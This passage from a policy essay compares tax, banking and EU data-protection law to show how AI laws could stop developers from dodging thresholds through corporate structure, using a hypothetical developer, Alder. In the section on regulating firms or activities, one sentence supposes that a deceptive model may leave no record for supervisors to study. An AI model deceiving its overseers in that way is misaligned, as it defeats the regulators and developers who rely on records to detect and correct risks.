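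The global minimum tax relies on these accounts. It aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they operate, and applies to groups with consolidated revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years. A group can't escape by not preparing consolidated accounts, because the rules then go by what those accounts would have contained. A subsidiary left out of the accounts because it was too small still counts as a member of the group.

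Two details of the tax rules would be useful in an AI law. First, when groups merge, the rules add their revenues for earlier years, so a rich buyer and a small target are not treated as a new group. New York's test could leave a gap of up to a year after such a merger. Second, a joint venture that a parent at least half owns but does not consolidate is subject to the tax once the parent's group is covered, even though the venture's own sales don't count towards the €750 million threshold. Under a similar AI rule, Alder Compute could have duties without anyone having to decide whether Alder Holdings controls it.

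The requirement of two years in four would suit an AI law less well. Suppose Alder's revenue was above New York's $500 million line in both 2026 and 2027 and fell below it after the sale of Apps. A two-in-four test would keep Alder Research covered until the end of 2030, two years longer than New York's test would. But a new developer that first earned $500 million in 2027 would not be covered until 2029, and it might have released several generations of models by then.

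Companies have also avoided accounting rules. American companies could once leave a special-purpose vehicle out of their accounts if outside investors contributed as little as 3 percent of its assets. The energy company Enron used such vehicles to hide debts before it collapsed in 2001. Whether a company must include a vehicle in its accounts now depends on who directs the vehicle's most important activities and who bears its gains and losses. Meta used that test when it left its Louisiana data centre out of its accounts.

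Consolidation also stops at the highest company. An individual does not prepare group accounts, so two businesses owned by the same person can be separate groups. SpaceX, xAI and X would probably have been separate groups under this test when Elon Musk controlled all three but they had no common parent company.

| Ownership of two companies | New York's affiliate test | US controlled-group test | Consolidated accounts |
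|---|---|---|---|
| One parent owns all of both | Together | Together | Together |
| One individual owns 70 percent of each | Together | Together | Separate |
| Three founders each own a third of both | Separate, unless they act in concert | Together | Separate |
| Thousands of small investors own both | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Under the minimum tax, if a subsidiary pays too little, its own country can collect the difference first. If that country doesn't, the parent's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The United States argued that its own minimum taxes on American groups were enough, and in January 2026 the countries that negotiate the rules agreed to narrow the tax. Their "side-by-side" arrangement removes the second and third steps for groups with an American parent, for financial years starting in 2026 or later.

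Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent and does not collect the difference between that and the minimum rate. Ignoring some deductions, the shortfall is €10 million, and under the arrangement other countries can no longer collect it. If that country had its own minimum tax, the group would still have to pay it there. The €750 million test still covers the same groups, but which countries can collect the shortfall now depends on the parent's nationality. A similar exemption in an AI law would have a much wider effect, because most of the leading developers have American parents.

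### Who spends the money on research?

American tax rules let companies in the same group sign a cost-sharing agreement, a contract that divides the cost of research according to the benefit each company expects. Typically, the parent keeps the right to use the results in the United States, while a foreign subsidiary pays its share of the costs and gets the rights elsewhere. The researchers don't have to move or change employer.

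Suppose Alder Research spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, and a new subsidiary, Alder Overseas, expects half the benefit and reimburses $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers a company that spends $1 billion, so it covers Alder Research only if the reimbursed $600 million still counts as spending.

| How the law counts | Result |
|---|---|
| The cost each company finally bears | $600 million each, so neither is covered |
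| The cost of the research each company performs | $1.2 billion for Alder Research, which is covered |
| Both companies' payments, added together | $1.8 billion, which counts the reimbursement twice |
| The group's payments to staff and outsiders | $1.2 billion, so the group is covered |

Alder could produce the first result without a special scheme. Many technology groups have signed such agreements for tax reasons, so a developer could fall outside a spending test because of a contract its tax department wrote years earlier. Adding up both companies' payments, on the other hand, overstates the group's spending. A group that spent $700 million and shared half of it would appear to spend $1.05 billion.

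The last method is the most accurate, and consolidated accounts already use it. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, though not the part that goes to AI. Counting the whole group would still miss spending by an independent partner. If Alder and Cedar each paid half of a $1.2 billion project, neither group's accounts would show $1 billion. A law could instead count the full cost of any research that a developer performs or directs, whoever pays for it.

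Tax disputes also show that people argue over whether share-based pay counts as a cost. Altera, a chipmaker, left employees' share-based pay out of the costs it shared with a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the rule that required Altera to include it. AI developers pay their researchers heavily in shares, so a laboratory with $700 million in cash costs and $500 million in share awards could be above or below the $1 billion threshold unless the law specifies whether share awards count.

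An AI law could avoid the most difficult of these disputes. A subsidiary that joins a cost-sharing agreement must pay for existing technology, which is hard to value. When Amazon made such an agreement with its Luxembourg subsidiary in 2005, it valued this payment at about $255 million, while the US tax authority put it at about $3.5 billion. The courts largely sided with Amazon. A spending trigger depends only on how much the group spent, which leaves much less room for disagreement.

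### What an AI law can borrow

Counting the whole group is the tax lesson that transfers most easily to AI law. It would prevent Alder from dividing revenue or research costs among its subsidiaries, and a regulator would not have to prove why Alder had set them up. Consolidated accounts, which an auditor has already checked, would provide much of the evidence. A company that tells investors Alder Apps belongs to the group can hardly deny it to a regulator. Private developers often publish no accounts, so the regulator would need the power to demand them. Accounts also don't show who trained a model or how many operations it took.

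Tax authorities can tolerate a failure rate that would be too high for frontier AI. According to Onji, companies that split themselves up cost Japan about 22 billion yen in 1990, or roughly 0.5 percent of its VAT revenue, even though more than a tenth of the new group companies were set up for tax reasons. But if there are only five to ten American developers at the frontier, a single one outside the law could account for a tenth to a fifth of the most capable models.

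Delay also matters less in tax. The Supreme Court decided Vogel's case in January 1982, more than six years after the last tax year in dispute, but this did little lasting harm because the losing side could pay what it owed with interest. The British authority can likewise collect years of unpaid VAT if it proves that two businesses were always one.

If Alder published the flagship's weights after arguing that none of its companies had to test the model, a court might decide six years later that Alder Research should have tested it. The court could fine Alder and order the tests, but people would already have copied the weights, and nobody could recall them. An AI law therefore has to settle who is responsible before release, or make someone carry out the duty while the dispute continues. The EU already requires a provider that disputes its model's systemic risk to carry out its duties during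 the dispute.

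## What did banking law learn about companies that stay just outside its reach?

Banking law also has to settle in advance who is responsible, because a bank can fail within days while a lawsuit takes years. In the United States, federal supervision of a bank's owner depends on how the law defines "bank" and "control". Companies have repeatedly arranged their business to fall just outside one definition or the other.

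### Four definitions of a bank

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that owned banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It also largely kept them out of other industries, so that a manufacturer could not own a bank and steer its lending.

At first the Act covered only companies that controlled two or more banks, so a company could own one very large bank and any other business it liked. In the late 1960s many of the biggest banks took advantage of this by setting up parent companies, as the future Citibank did in 1968. Congress extended the Act to owners of a single bank in 1970.

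As Congress extended the law to more owners, it also narrowed the definition of "bank". The Supreme Court traced the changes in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986, reproduced by FindLaw). The original definition included some industrial banks, state-chartered lenders that the Federal Reserve saw no reason to cover. In 1966 Congress excluded them, and in 1970 it excluded institutions that made no commercial loans.

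| Year | What counted as a bank | Who could stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company | Owners of only one bank |
| 1966 | An institution whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw on demand | Owners of only one bank, and institutions that could insist on notice |
| 1970 | An institution that took such deposits and also made commercial loans | Institutions that gave up either activity |
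| 1987 | Any bank with federal deposit insurance, or any institution that did both | Industrial banks and a few other exceptions |

Each exclusion was reasonable, but after 1970 a company could own something very like a bank if that institution gave up one of the two activities. Some of these "nonbank banks" lent to businesses and offered NOW accounts, which worked like checking accounts except that the bank could require notice before a withdrawal, though it rarely did. Others offered ordinary checking accounts but bought companies' short-term debt on the open market instead of lending to them directly.

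The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Merrill Lynch and the retailer J.C. Penney were among the companies entering the business. Dimension Financial had applied to open 31 nonbank banks in 25 states, and another federal agency had given preliminary approval to hundreds of applications.

In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to bring these companies under banking law by changing its rules. It redefined a demand deposit as one that the bank paid on demand "as a matter of practice", and widened "commercial loan" to include buying companies' debt on the market. The Supreme Court struck down both changes without dissent. It accepted that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as checking accounts, but held that a legal right to payment on demand could not mean a usual practice of paying on demand. The Federal Reserve had also weakened its case in the 1970s by reading "commercial loan"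 narrowly. Even the Justice Department opposed the Federal Reserve, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance*.

The Federal Reserve had express power to make rules preventing evasion of the Act. The court said the agency could use this power only within the boundaries Congress had set, not to change them. In *Anderson v. Abbott*, by contrast, the court had relied on a statute's purpose when it stopped investors from escaping a debt.

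New York's regulator could face the same objection if it made a rule treating Elm, which bought Alder's weights but trained nothing, as a frontier developer. A New York court would not have to follow a federal decision about a banking statute, but Elm's lawyers would cite it. An anti-avoidance rule is safer if the legislature writes it into the definition.

Congress rewrote the definition in 1987 to include any bank with federal deposit insurance, whatever loans it made. Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, but Congress limited those banks' growth to 7 percent a year. The new test was harder to avoid because few people would put their savings in an uninsured bank. New York's compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer that planned a training run of 1.1×10^26 operations could stop at 0.9×10^26 and the model would probably be only slightly less capable.

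### The carmakers' banks

The 1987 Act left an exception for industrial banks, and large manufacturers are using it in 2026. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, explains in *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies* (2021) that a company can own an industrial bank without coming under the Federal Reserve's supervision as a bank holding company. An industrial bank with more than $100 million in assets generally can't accept demand deposits, but Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) confirms that it can still offer consumers NOW accounts. These banks can therefore still use the technicality that the Supreme Court upheld in 1986.

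On 22 January 2026 the FDIC conditionally approved deposit insurance for banks that Ford and General Motors plan to own. It has also cleared the way for a bank owned by Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Fiat cars, according to American Banker's *FDIC clears way for Stellantis ILC charter*. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calls the exception a loophole because industrial banks offer much the same products as other banks, but their parent companies can run any business.

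The FDIC has filled part of the gap by imposing conditions on individual banks. PwC's *Our Take* (2026) reports that the Ford and General Motors banks must hold capital, which can absorb losses, equal to at least 15 percent of their assets. Their parents must agree to support them, and the banks need permission before they buy services from sister companies. These conditions give the parent a definite duty without making it a bank holding company. But they apply only if the FDIC is willing to impose them, and in July 2025 it withdrew a proposed rule that would have made applicants prove their independence from their parents.

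Banks have not fought the carmakers very hard. They worry more about a company like Walmart or Amazon using the exception, according to American Banker's *ILCs rankle banks, but other priorities mute opposition*. An exception that seems harmless for its present users can matter much more when a larger company uses it.

### Control without a majority

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company can control a bank without holding a majority of its shares. It has control if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, can choose most of its directors, or exercises what the Federal Reserve finds to be a controlling influence over its management or policies.

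A quarter of the votes can be enough to control a company when the other shareholders are small and scattered. Suppose one investor holds 25 percent of the shares and only half of the other shares are voted. The votes cast then represent 62.5 percent of all shares, so the investor needs just over 6.25 percentage points more for a majority, or about one in six of the other votes cast.

If an investor has less than 25 percent of the votes, the Federal Reserve looks at its other ties to the bank. Under its 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with 5 percent of the votes has control if its dealings with the bank make up at least 10 percent of the bank's revenue or expenses. That 10 percent threshold falls to 5 percent for an investor with 10 percent of the votes, and to 2 percent for one with 15 percent. A stake of one third of the total equity also creates a presumption of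 control, even if most of the shares carry no votes. The investor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This test would settle some of the difficult cases under New York's AI law. Alder Holdings and the infrastructure fund each own half of Alder Compute, so both would control it, and its $100 million in sales would count towards Alder's total. That would keep Alder Research a large frontier developer in the version of the Apps sale with a $250 million licence fee. Birch, the laboratory with no revenue, would also become a large frontier developer if a rich company held a quarter of its votes. Microsoft, which owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, would control it alongside the OpenAI Foundation if that stake carried ordinary votes.

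The banking test can also link companies whose ties are too weak for some purposes. Four investors with 25 percent each would all control the same start-up, and adding up the revenue of all four would exaggerate its resources. A low threshold makes more sense for deciding whose records a regulator can inspect than for deciding who must pay a fine. The test also does little about Fir, the shell deployer, if Alder owns no shares in Fir and only sells it a licence. The Federal Reserve can find control through a contract, but usually only if the contract gives one company a large say in how the other is run.

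### How Deutsche Bank moved one subsidiary

Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, held most of its American business through a company called Taunus, which had about $373 billion in assets. Taunus owned a US bank as well as a large securities business, so it was a bank holding company. For about a decade the Federal Reserve had exempted such companies from American capital requirements if their foreign parents were financially healthy. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the exemption ended in 2015.

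On 1 February 2012, Deutsche Bank moved its US bank from Taunus to a separate part of the group. Taunus stopped being a bank holding company because it no longer owned a bank, but it kept its securities business. Barclays, a British bank, had already made a similar change. The Local's *Deutsche Bank plans restructuring to dodge US regulations* (2011) cites a newspaper report that this removed a capital shortfall at Barclays of possibly more than $12 billion.

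People disagreed about the motive. Fortune's *European banks try to get around Dodd-Frank* (2012) presented the change as an escape from rules that American rivals had to follow. A banking source quoted in *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* denied that the aim was evasion and said the holding company had no use for billions of dollars in extra capital. According to the International Business Times, the bank said its regulated American companies had always had enough capital. Both accounts could be true. The money might have been more useful elsewhere in the group, but American supervisors wanted it in the United States in case the German parent could not send it during a crisis.

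The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 without having to decide who was right. Its rule required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in American assets, not counting branches, to put nearly all their American subsidiaries under one US holding company by July 2016. That company had to meet American capital requirements whether or not it owned a bank, so moving a subsidiary within the group no longer changed whether the requirements applied.

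But banks could still shrink their American subsidiaries or do some of the work from abroad. *DB adjusts legal structure*, a post on the finance blog The OTC Space, describes Deutsche Bank's plan to cut about $100 billion from its $600 billion in American assets. It speculates that some trades might move to a European company in the group. Banks could also work through branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself and which the rule did not cover.

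New York's affiliate test counts the whole group's revenue, so it already handles a simple move like Deutsche Bank's. But New York does not require a foreign developer to keep a properly funded company in the United States. Such a company could pay a fine, which the EU's authorised representative does not have to do.

### BCCI and the group that no one supervised

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how dangerous it can be for each supervisor to see only part of a banking group. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Its holding company and one main bank were in Luxembourg, another main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. It eventually operated in about 70 countries.

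No supervisor was responsible for the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg's authorities oversaw a BCCI bank that did most of its business elsewhere, but had no power to supervise the holding company. Until 1987 the group's two main banks had different auditors, so BCCI could hide losses by moving them between companies. Supervisors from several countries began meeting about BCCI in 1988 but did not close it until July 1991, after an auditors' report described fraud on a huge scale.

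BCCI had also secretly taken control of First American, a bank in Washington, through investors who appeared to be buying it for themselves. When seeking approval, they assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI would have no control. The agency could not apply the 25 percent test correctly while it had false information about who owned the shares.

In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from several countries, agreed that each international bank should have a capable home authority supervising it on a consolidated basis. Other countries could restrict a bank without such a supervisor or refuse it entry. The United States had enacted a similar requirement in 1991. A European directive of 1995 told authorities to refuse a licence if a bank's links with other companies prevented effective supervision. A bank with a confusing structure therefore had to show, before it could open,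 that supervisors could understand its structure.

Supervisors now have a much fuller view of American banking groups. Omarova and Tahyar (2013) describe comprehensive regulation of the parent and its non-bank affiliates as a core principle of US financial regulation. New York's AI regulator, by contrast, could know from the disclosure statement who owned Alder Research without learning that Alder IP held the weights or that Alder Compute had opened a site abroad. Nothing suggests that AI developers are hiding fraud as BCCI did, but a regulator could miss a risk even in an honest group if each official saw only one company.

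### Who is the true lender?

Some lenders do business through a bank they don't own. Many American states cap the interest lenders can charge. But federal law lets a bank charge customers anywhere in the country the rate its home state allows, and some states, including Utah, set no general cap. A non-bank lender that wants to charge 150 percent in a state with a 36 percent cap can therefore pay a Utah bank to issue the loan. The lender finds the customer, buys the loan from the bank a few days later and collects the payments.

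If a customer or a state sues, the court may have to decide which company really made the loan. Some courts look only at whose name is on the contract. Others ask which company has the "predominant economic interest", meaning it stands to gain or lose the most from the loan. In 2014, West Virginia's highest court upheld a ruling that the true lender was CashCall, a non-bank, and not the South Dakota bank that issued the loans. CashCall had agreed to buy the loans within days and to protect the bank against losses, so the bank risked very little.

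In October 2020 the federal agency that supervises national banks issued a rule that treated a bank as the lender if the loan contract named it as such or if it provided the money on the day of the loan. The rule was clear, but critics said it would protect the arrangements that states wanted to stop. Congress repealed it in June 2021. A few months earlier, Illinois had written the economic test into its own law, along with a test based on who markets the loan and has the right to buy it.

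Companies adjust to an economic test too. In 2016 LendingClub, an online lender, changed its contract with WebBank so that part of the bank's income depended on whether borrowers repaid. Whether a change like this satisfies the test depends on how much risk the bank really takes, which a court can't settle by reading one clause.

CashCall used its partner's name to gain the partner's legal privileges, while a developer behind a shell deployer, like Alder behind Fir, would use the other company's name to shift duties and liability onto it. Asking which company holds the economic interest can expose both arrangements. Suppose Fir collects $10 million a year from users and passes $9 million to Alder, which runs the servers and promises to pay Fir's legal costs. A court applying the Illinois approach would probably treat Alder as the true deployer. If Fir instead paid Alder a flat $1 million,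 kept the rest, ran its own servers and paid its own legal costs, Fir would be the more natural choice.

The comparison is weaker for disasters. When a borrower doesn't repay, either the bank or the lender loses the money, so a court can ask which one. But Fir has too little money to cover more than a small part of the losses from a disaster, and if Alder is not liable, the victims bear almost all of them. A court would then learn nothing useful by asking which company bears the risk. A true-deployer test for AI would work better if it were based on who earns most of the money and who can change or switch off the model.

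### Regulating firms or regulating activities

Financial regulators have long argued over whether to regulate firms or the things firms do. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, distinguish the two approaches by what a rule restricts. An activity-based rule restricts one activity regardless of the rest of the firm's business. A cap on home loans relative to the value of the house is one example, if it applies to every lender. An entity-based rule restricts a combination of activities inside one firm. Capital requirements do this because they tie the money a bank must have for absorbing losses to the risks of all its lending.

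These definitions classify a law by the duties it imposes, not by what makes it apply, so a law that applies only to large companies could still consist entirely of activity-based rules.

Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argue that the choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on where a crisis begins. Activity-based rules work better when an activity can break down even though the firms performing it remain healthy, and when regulators can make that activity safe by itself. Entity-based rules work better when a firm's failure would cause the damage. Banks fail largely because they combine activities, such as taking deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow and lending the money for 30 years. A rule that covered only deposits or only loans would not fully address that danger.

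The case of AIG, an American insurance group, is strong evidence for regulating some firms as a whole. State supervisors oversaw its insurance companies, but another part of the group sold enormous amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments. AIG also lent out its insurers' securities and put much of the cash it received into mortgage investments. When house prices fell, both businesses needed cash at the same time, and in 2008 the government had to rescue the group.

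The market turmoil of March 2020 supports the other side. Many investors in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, had to post more cash as prices moved. Borio and colleagues explain that each firm protected itself by saving cash, which could harm the market as a whole. Supervising any one firm more closely would not have solved the problem, because the problem came from a rule that affected all the firms in the same way.

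A legislature that regulates only firms or only activities leaves gaps. The IMF (2014) illustrates this with a grid of firms and activities. A rule for banks doesn't cover lending that moves to non-banks, and a bank can move into other risky business that a rule for loans doesn't cover. Lending moved to non-banks after 2008, when their share of new American home loans nearly doubled in eight years, partly because the rules for banks had become stricter.

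One argument for activity-based rules is fairness, since firms that do the same thing would follow the same rules. Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements argues in *Fintech regulation* (2021) that equal treatment matters less than financial stability, and that large technology companies need more entity-based rules. But he accepts, in a passage that Skinner (2021) quotes, that activity-based rules may be enough for protecting consumers and preventing money laundering. In those areas the harm is much the same whichever company causes it.

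Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of AI developers with banks is therefore strongest for risks that come from a combination of things inside one company. The financial evidence suggests this division for AI:

| AI risk | Does it depend on a combination inside one company? | Better-supported approach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of training methods | Yes: staff, security and research | Regulate the company |
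| Dangerous internal use of a powerful model | Yes: the model, its tools and the people overseeing it | Regulate the company |
| Discrimination in hiring | Mostly no: any employer can cause it | Regulate the activity |
| Sexual images made without consent | Mostly no: many services can produce them | Regulate the activity |
| Help with a biological weapon | Partly: the developer's safeguards matter, but smaller developers' models could help too | Use both |

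Finance offers only indirect evidence for these choices. A bank's losses appear in its accounts, and supervisors can study several past crises, but a deceptive model may leave no comparable record. Borio and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rule for important risks. That also makes sense when a regulator isn't sure where the danger will begin.

### Designating firms by name

The Dodd-Frank Act lets US regulators choose individual non-bank firms for stricter supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury secretary chairs, can place a firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Designation requires the votes of two thirds of the council's voting members, including the chair. A firm can't avoid it just by staying below a published threshold, because the council considers the firm's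 size, debts, links to other firms and existing supervision together.

The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* (Labonte and Webel, 2018) describes how none was still on the list by October 2018. GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, offers the best evidence that designation can change a company. It cut its assets by more than half, relied less on short-term borrowing and stopped lending to American consumers. The council released GE Capital because the company had become less dangerous, not because it had found a loophole in a definition.

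The designation also stayed in force after the company changed its legal form. In 2015 the designated company merged into its parent, which transferred the business to a new subsidiary. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) notes that the new company became subject to the designation. New York's AI law has no similar rule.

The other cases are less encouraging. AIG did most of its shrinking before the council designated it. Prudential grew while designated, although it reduced its borrowing and its exposure to the biggest banks. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs of designation or assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. MetLife spun off a business with about $220 billion in assets only after winning the case.

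FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (March 2026) proposed that the council deal with risky activities first and designate a firm only if that failed and the benefits of designation justified its costs. Jonathan Gould, a council member who had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, argued that the proposal would address risks at their source, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. But the council can only recommend rules on activities to other agencies, which may refuse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) raised this objection to an earlier version of the policy. The council was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

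A similar power would be practical for AI because a regulator would have few frontier developers to consider. The power could cover Birch despite its lack of revenue, or a developer that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. But officials would have to be willing to use the power. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the council selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee, which should have met every three months, did not meet once.

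## What did data-protection law learn about who is responsible and where?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, puts its main duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company becomes a controller by making those decisions, even if it has never registered with a regulator. Officials therefore do not have to choose the responsible company in advance, as they do under the American power to designate firms by name.

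### Whoever decides is responsible

A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. If a shop hires a payroll company, the shop is the controller because it decides whom to pay and what information that requires. The payroll company is the processor, even if it holds all the data and chooses the software. A controller does not need access to the data.

The EDPB (2020), a board of the EU's national data-protection regulators, calls these concepts functional because they depend on what each party actually does. A contract can be useful evidence but isn't decisive, since companies could otherwise assign responsibility to whomever they liked. If the payroll company started using salary data to sell loans, it would become a controller for that activity, regardless of the label in its contract.

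Two organisations can also be joint controllers, as a Lithuanian case shows. In 2020 the health minister told the National Public Health Centre to obtain an app for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. A private company built the app, and the Centre advised it on details such as the questions to ask users. The app appeared in app stores with a privacy policy that named both as controllers. But the Centre never bought the app, for lack of funding, and never formally approved its release. The data-protection regulator fined the Centre, which argued that it was not a controller.

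The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that the Centre could be a controller because it had commissioned the app and helped decide why and how the app would collect data. The Centre could be responsible even though it had processed no data itself, but not if it had expressly objected before the app's release. According to the court's press release, which IEU Monitoring reproduces, joint controllers do not need a formal arrangement, and "converging decisions" are enough.

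Companies that jointly control data can be responsible for different stages of its processing. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. In 2019 the court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. An AI law could similarly separate responsibility for training a model from responsibility for releasing it.

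### Google's advertising office in Spain

The company that makes the decisions may be in another country. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained in 2010 that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover debts. Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States, while its subsidiary Google Spain only sold advertising space. The EU law of the time applied to processing "in the context of the activities" of a controller's establishment in an EU country. Google argued that its search engine's processing did not meet this condition.

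According to the part of the judgment reproduced by Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, the Greek government agreed with Google, while four other governments and the European Commission supported Costeja González. In 2014 the CJEU decided against Google. The court found that the search engine and the advertising were "inextricably linked", because the ads made the search engine profitable and the search engine displayed the ads. EU law therefore applied to the search engine, and Google had to consider requests to remove links from the results for a person's name.

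The court used Google Spain's presence to apply the law to its American parent, which remained the controller because it made the decisions. If Alder had a Paris office that sold subscriptions to its chatbot, a court could use the same reasoning to connect the office's sales with work that Alder Research did in California.

A company could avoid this reasoning by having no local office, so the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The AI Act treats foreign providers similarly.

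### Google's head office in Ireland

A company with offices in several EU countries could face a different regulator in each. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the regulator in the country of the company's main establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if another EU office decides why and how to process the data, and has the power to have its decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment.

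In May 2018 two campaign groups complained to the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, about how Google treated users of its Android phone software. Inside Privacy's *Google fined €50 million in France for GDPR violation* reports that the groups represented 9,974 people. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google LLC, the American company, €50 million for failing to inform users properly and failing to obtain valid consent for personalised advertising. Google replied that only the Irish regulator could have led the case, because Google Ireland was its European head office.

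France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), upheld the fine because Google LLC alone developed and operated Android and decided how to use the data. Google Ireland was a substantial company. The CNIL's *Deliberation of Restricted Committee SAN-2020-012 of 7 December 2020* (2020), from a later case, puts its workforce at around 9,000 and its 2018 turnover at more than €38 billion. But there was no evidence that the Irish company managed Google's other European subsidiaries. Even the Irish regulator had said publicly in August 2018 that it was not Google's lead authority. Google therefore had no main establishment in the EU, and each national regulator could act in its own country.

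Google gave its Irish company new responsibilities for European data on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine and too late to affect the case. The episode suggests that a company can obtain a lead regulator by moving real decisions to an EU office, but not just by calling that office its headquarters.

In 2024 the EDPB took the same view as the French court. EFDPO's *EDPB clarifies notion of main establishment* explains that the one-stop-shop applies only if there is evidence that an EU office makes the relevant decisions. Regulators can demand information and reject a company's claim, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

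### Facebook moves 1.5 billion users

Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook Ireland. The GDPR covers data processing connected with an EU establishment wherever the people concerned live, so a user in Brazil could have relied on it. A month before the law took effect, Facebook confirmed that it would keep only its European users with the Irish company.

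The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, a Reuters report, counts 1.52 billion users in the regions Facebook moved out of the law's reach and 370 million in Europe. Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and made the change because EU law required specific wording in privacy notices. But the users it moved could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts. LinkedIn made a similar change the same spring.

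Under the functional test, a new contract alone would not have been enough to take Brazilian users out of the GDPR, which could still have applied if Facebook Ireland had continued to decide how to use their data. But Facebook could transfer those decisions to its American parent too. It could not remove its European users in the same way, because the GDPR protects people in the EU even when a foreign company serves them.

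A law based on where users are works less well for the most serious AI risks. Someone in Brazil could use a model to help make a biological weapon, and the victims might be people in France who had never used the model. If Alder withdrew its flagship from Europe, it could avoid the EU's rules, but Europeans would still face that danger.

### Fines based on the whole undertaking

A group can also limit its exposure by giving its legal duties to a subsidiary with little revenue. The GDPR counters this by calculating the maximum fine from the turnover of the whole undertaking. In EU competition law, where the concept comes from, an undertaking is an economic unit, even if it consists of several legal persons. It normally includes a parent and any subsidiary whose conduct the parent decisively influences, and courts presume such influence when the parent owns all of the subsidiary's shares.

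Deutsche Wohnen, a German property group, owned about 163,000 homes through subsidiaries, and other group companies managed them. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection regulator fined the parent about €14.4 million for keeping tenants' data without proper arrangements for deleting it. A Berlin court closed the case, ruling that German law required the regulator to first attribute the offence to an identified person, such as a manager.

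The CJEU rejected that requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). A regulator can fine a company directly if the company is the controller and broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The court also held that the concept of an undertaking affects only the size of a fine, not whether a company is liable for one. Belonging to the same group as a controller therefore does not make a company responsible under the GDPR.

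A Danish case against the furniture chain ILVA concerned how far a fine should reflect the size of a company's group. ILVA had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Its turnover was about €241 million, and its group's was about €881 million. Prosecutors sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), based partly on the group's turnover. The trial court imposed only 100,000 kroner and considered only ILVA's own turnover, because prosecutors had charged nobody else and ILVA ran an independent retail business.

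The CJEU confirmed in *ILVA A/S* (2025) that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. On the figures above, that maximum is about €35 million, which is 4 percent of the group's turnover. If only ILVA's own turnover counted, the GDPR's alternative limit of €20 million would have applied, because 4 percent of that turnover is about €9.6 million. The prosecutors had asked for far less than either limit. The judges added that the actual fine must also reflect the offender's real economic capacity, including whether it belongs to a larger undertaking. A Danish appeal court then raised the fine to 1.5 million kroner, according to Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025).

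The EU AI Act is less clear about whose turnover counts. Its penalty for banned practices refers to an undertaking (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*), but its penalty for providers of general-purpose models refers only to "their annual total worldwide turnover" (European Commission, *Article 101*).

| Rule | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Whose turnover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, most serious breaches | €20 million or 4 percent | The undertaking's |
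| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7 percent | The undertaking's |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent | The provider's |

A provider could argue that legislators must have meant something different when they included "undertaking" in one penalty and left it out of another. The Commission could reply that fines for model providers must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same words that led the judges in both GDPR cases to consider the whole group's resources. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that the ILVA ruling could set a precedent for the AI Act. The Commission's detailed rules for these proceedings, adopted in July 2026, do not settle the question.

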